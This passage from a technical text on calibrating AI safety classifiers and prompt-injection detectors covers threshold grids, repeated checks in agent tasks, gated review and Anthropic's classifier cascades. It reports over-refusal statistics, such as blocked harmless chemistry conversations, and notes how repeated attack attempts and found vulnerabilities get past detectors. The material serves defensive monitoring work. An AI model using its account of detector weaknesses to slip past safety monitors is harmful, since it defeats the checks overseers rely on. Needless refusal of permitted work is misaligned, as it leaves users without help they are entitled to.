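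Alotaibi and Ahmed's full system had seven safeguards, any of which could stop a request. They calculated from separate measurements of each safeguard that the system would refuse 60% of legitimate test prompts, but the assembled system refused 83%. Some safeguards add a system prompt or alter the user's text, so later safeguards respond to a different input and the formulas above no longer apply. The four safeguards with adjustable thresholds had each met a 1% FPR limit on ordinary instructions, so their combined FPR on similar text would be at most 4%. But the test prompts resembled harmful requests, and the other three safeguards had no such limit.

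### Sweeping two thresholds together

To sweep two thresholds, the tester saves both scores for every validation prompt and counts the errors for each pair of thresholds on a grid. The tester then drops any pair if another does at least as well on both FPR and TPR and better on at least one of them. The remaining pairs form a trade-off curve for the whole system.

This invented example has 1,000 legitimate prompts and 200 attacks. The system blocks a prompt if either detector flags it. Each cell gives the number of false positives, then the number of attacks caught.

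| | Semantic: high threshold | Semantic: middle threshold | Semantic: low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly: high threshold | 2, 90 | 6, 120 | 10, 150 |
| Anomaly: middle threshold | 6, 94 | 10, 124 | 14, 154 |
| Anomaly: low threshold | 10, 98 | 14, 128 | 18, 158 |

An FPR budget of 1% allows the system ten false positives. Dividing the budget equally puts the operator at the centre of the table, with five false positives from each detector and 124 attacks caught. Raising the anomaly threshold *and* lowering the semantic one catches 150 attacks with the same ten false positives. An operator who varies one threshold at a time would miss this setting and conclude that the centre is the best choice, because lowering either threshold alone exceeds the budget and raising either alone loses attacks. The semantic detector should get most of the budget, because allowing the anomaly detector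 more false positives catches very few additional attacks.

Only five of the nine pairs remain: the top row and the two lower cells in the right-hand column. A full grid over 1,200 distinct scores for each detector would have 1.44 million pairs, but 50 thresholds per detector, spaced more closely at low FPRs, give only 2,500. Trying more pairs makes a separate test set more important.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a sweep of this kind at Anthropic. They tried combinations of thresholds for an input classifier and an output classifier, and chose the pair with the highest TPR on a set of jailbreaks, subject to three limits on the whole system. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the FPR could be at most 5% for single-turn queries and could increase by at most 0.5 percentage points for multi-turn ones. On OR-Bench, which tests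 for excessive refusals, the increase could be at most 5 points. They don't say whether they kept the evaluation jailbreaks out of this choice, but with only two thresholds and thousands of jailbreaks, any resulting bias should be small.

A system can instead combine the scores and apply one threshold to the result. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the logits of an activation probe and a small classifier, and the average stopped more attacks than either detector alone at the same refusal rate. The rank correlation between the probe's and the classifier's scores was also lower than that between two classifiers' scores. An average can catch an attack that scores moderately high on both detectors but falls below the threshold each would use separately. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the test set, but equal weights did almost as well for this pair.

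### Repeated checks in one task

An agent that reads 50 tool outputs during a task may run the detector 50 times. At an FPR of 1% per check, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, if the checks are independent. Keeping that chance at 1% would require an FPR of about 0.02% per check. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need around 15,000 legitimate outputs without a false positive to support that figure.

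Outputs within a task often come from the same website or concern the same subject, so their false alarms are probably correlated. The share of tasks with a false alarm could be as low as 1%, if the same tasks trigger all the false alarms, or as high as 50%, if no task triggers more than one. With strong correlation, fewer tasks fail, but a user whose work resembles an attack will see repeated alarms.

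An operator can avoid the independence assumption by recording the highest score in each of many complete, legitimate tasks and setting the threshold so that at most 1% of these scores reach it. Each task then counts as one observation, so a 1% limit requires at least 299 tasks instead of 299 prompts. The tasks should be about as long as real ones.

Extra checks help less with detection, because the detector may get only one chance to catch an injection in a single web page. An attacker can also keep trying, and against a detector with a TPR of 88%, ten independent attempts have a 72% chance of getting at least one attack through.

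### Allow, block or defer

Lan and colleagues at eBay studied a system that can also defer a decision. A fast detector, the gate, allows inputs with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the uncertain ones in between to a slower reviewer. They used GPT-5.5 as the reviewer and tested Jev and the two Prompt Guard 2 models as gates. For each gate, they sent more and more inputs to the reviewer, starting with the most uncertain, until the whole system missed at most 1% of attacks.

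| Gate | Inputs escalated | Attacks missed | System FPR | Cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 91.89% | 0.998% | 40.55% | 1.387 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 92.45% | 0.998% | 43.69% | 1.394 |
| Jev | 92.55% | 0.943% | 45.84% | 1.349 |

Every gate had to escalate more than 91.8% of inputs to the reviewer, so none of them reduced the reviewer's workload much. With the 86M model as the gate, the average decision took 3.7 seconds, compared with 3.9 seconds for the reviewer alone.

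The gates' misses explain much of the escalation. The 1% target allows only 419 misses, while the 86M model alone had 39,119 at a threshold of 0.5. The system therefore had to escalate at least 38,700 of those attacks, or 81% of all inputs. Many of them scored close to zero, so a narrow band around 0.5 would have excluded them.

The 91.8% also depends on the test data, in which 88% of inputs were attacks. In ordinary traffic, the escalation rate would depend almost entirely on how many legitimate inputs fall in the uncertain range, and the published results don't include that number.

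Lan and colleagues attribute the high FPR to the reviewer, which had flagged 98.6% of legitimate inputs in the calibration data at its threshold of 0.0527. The more inputs the gate escalates, the more closely the system's decisions match the reviewer's. The system's FPR of 41% to 46% is well below 98.6%, so either the gates allowed many legitimate inputs without review, or the reviewer flagged a smaller share of them in the test than in calibration, or both.

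Raising only the reviewer's threshold wouldn't fix the system. At 0.5, the reviewer missed 17.1% of attacks, and a system that escalates more than 90% of its inputs to the reviewer would miss most of those attacks too.

The cost column uses Lan and colleagues' illustrative costs of 1 for a false alarm and 100 for a missed attack, and adds 0.5 for each review. For the 86M gate, misses account for about 63% of the total, reviews for 33% and false alarms for 3%. Because so few inputs in this data are legitimate, blocking every input without a detector would cost 0.118 per input, less than a tenth of the cost of any of the three systems.

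Suppose that 100 of 100,000 requests in realistic traffic are attacks and that the 86M system keeps its error rates. Its false alarms alone would cost about 40,500, while allowing every request would cost 10,000. With these costs and error rates, the system would be worse than allowing everything in ordinary traffic, even though the better alternative on the test data was to block everything.

Lan and colleagues report no confidence intervals and warn against interpreting the differences of less than one percentage point between the gates' escalation rates. They also found the points in the table using the test labels, and present them as descriptions of the results, not as thresholds to deploy. If the attacks were independent, a measured miss rate of 0.998% would have a 95% interval of about 0.91% to 1.10%, so the same system could easily exceed the 1% target on new data. The real uncertainty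 is larger because many of the inputs are variants of one another.

How a study counts deferred inputs can also change its conclusions. Yang had no data on human reviewers and calculated every result twice, first counting referrals to a human as catches and then counting them as misses. The judge that referred most often had a miss rate of 1.4% under the first method and 9.8% under the second. Lan and colleagues avoided this problem by running a real reviewer and counting its mistakes.

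### Staged classifiers in production

Anthropic traded refusals against computing requirements on real traffic when it developed its classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Sharma and colleagues began with a prototype whose thresholds favoured security, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version with better training data, a broader definition of harmless content and new thresholds reduced false positives to about 1.74%.

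A separate system, limited to chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose much more among chemists. The classifiers blocked an additional 3.4% of harmless chemistry conversations and had an FPR of 26% on a set of very difficult chemistry questions.

Anthropic's next step was a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens everything, and one that needs more checks only what the first flags. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 object detector, in which a low-compute layer quickly rejected most images that didn't contain the object.

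A two-stage cascade runs a lightweight classifier first and blocks an input only if a second, more compute-intensive classifier also flags it. Cunningham and colleagues set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal tests, because the second classifier can't catch an attack that the first one misses. They set the second classifier's threshold so that, on its own, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat. A false alarm from the first classifier uses extra compute but causes a refusal only if the second classifier also flags the input.

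The small classifier ran on all traffic and sent about 10% of it to the large classifier. Because the small classifier was about a third of the large one's size, it accounted for roughly 77% of the total compute. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced it with an activation probe that used much less compute. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and for those exchanges the system applied its final threshold to a weighted average of the probe's and the large classifier's logits.

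| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (older design) | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that sees both input and output | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system has a slightly higher refusal rate than the cascade of two classifiers, but uses about an eighth as much compute. Moving from the single classifier to the cascade had already reduced compute by a factor of 5.4. A factor of three came from using a newer and better optimised compute-intensive classifier, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for everything else, including the cascade itself.

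Anthropic's public summary *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system requires roughly 1% more compute and that its refusal rate is 87% lower than the original system's. The baseline for that comparison is the original system's 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals, which amounts to about 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations and which Anthropic's earlier summary described as not statistically significant. The drop is about a third when measured against the 0.073% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues found for the older design in production.

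The figures in the table don't come from a controlled comparison. The systems guarded different models, and the final one ran for a month in a shadow deployment, which scores real traffic without blocking anything. The difference between 0.036% and 0.050% could come partly from the traffic. Hired attackers found one serious vulnerability in the final system and five in the cascade of two classifiers, too few to tell whether the design that needs less compute lets more attacks through.
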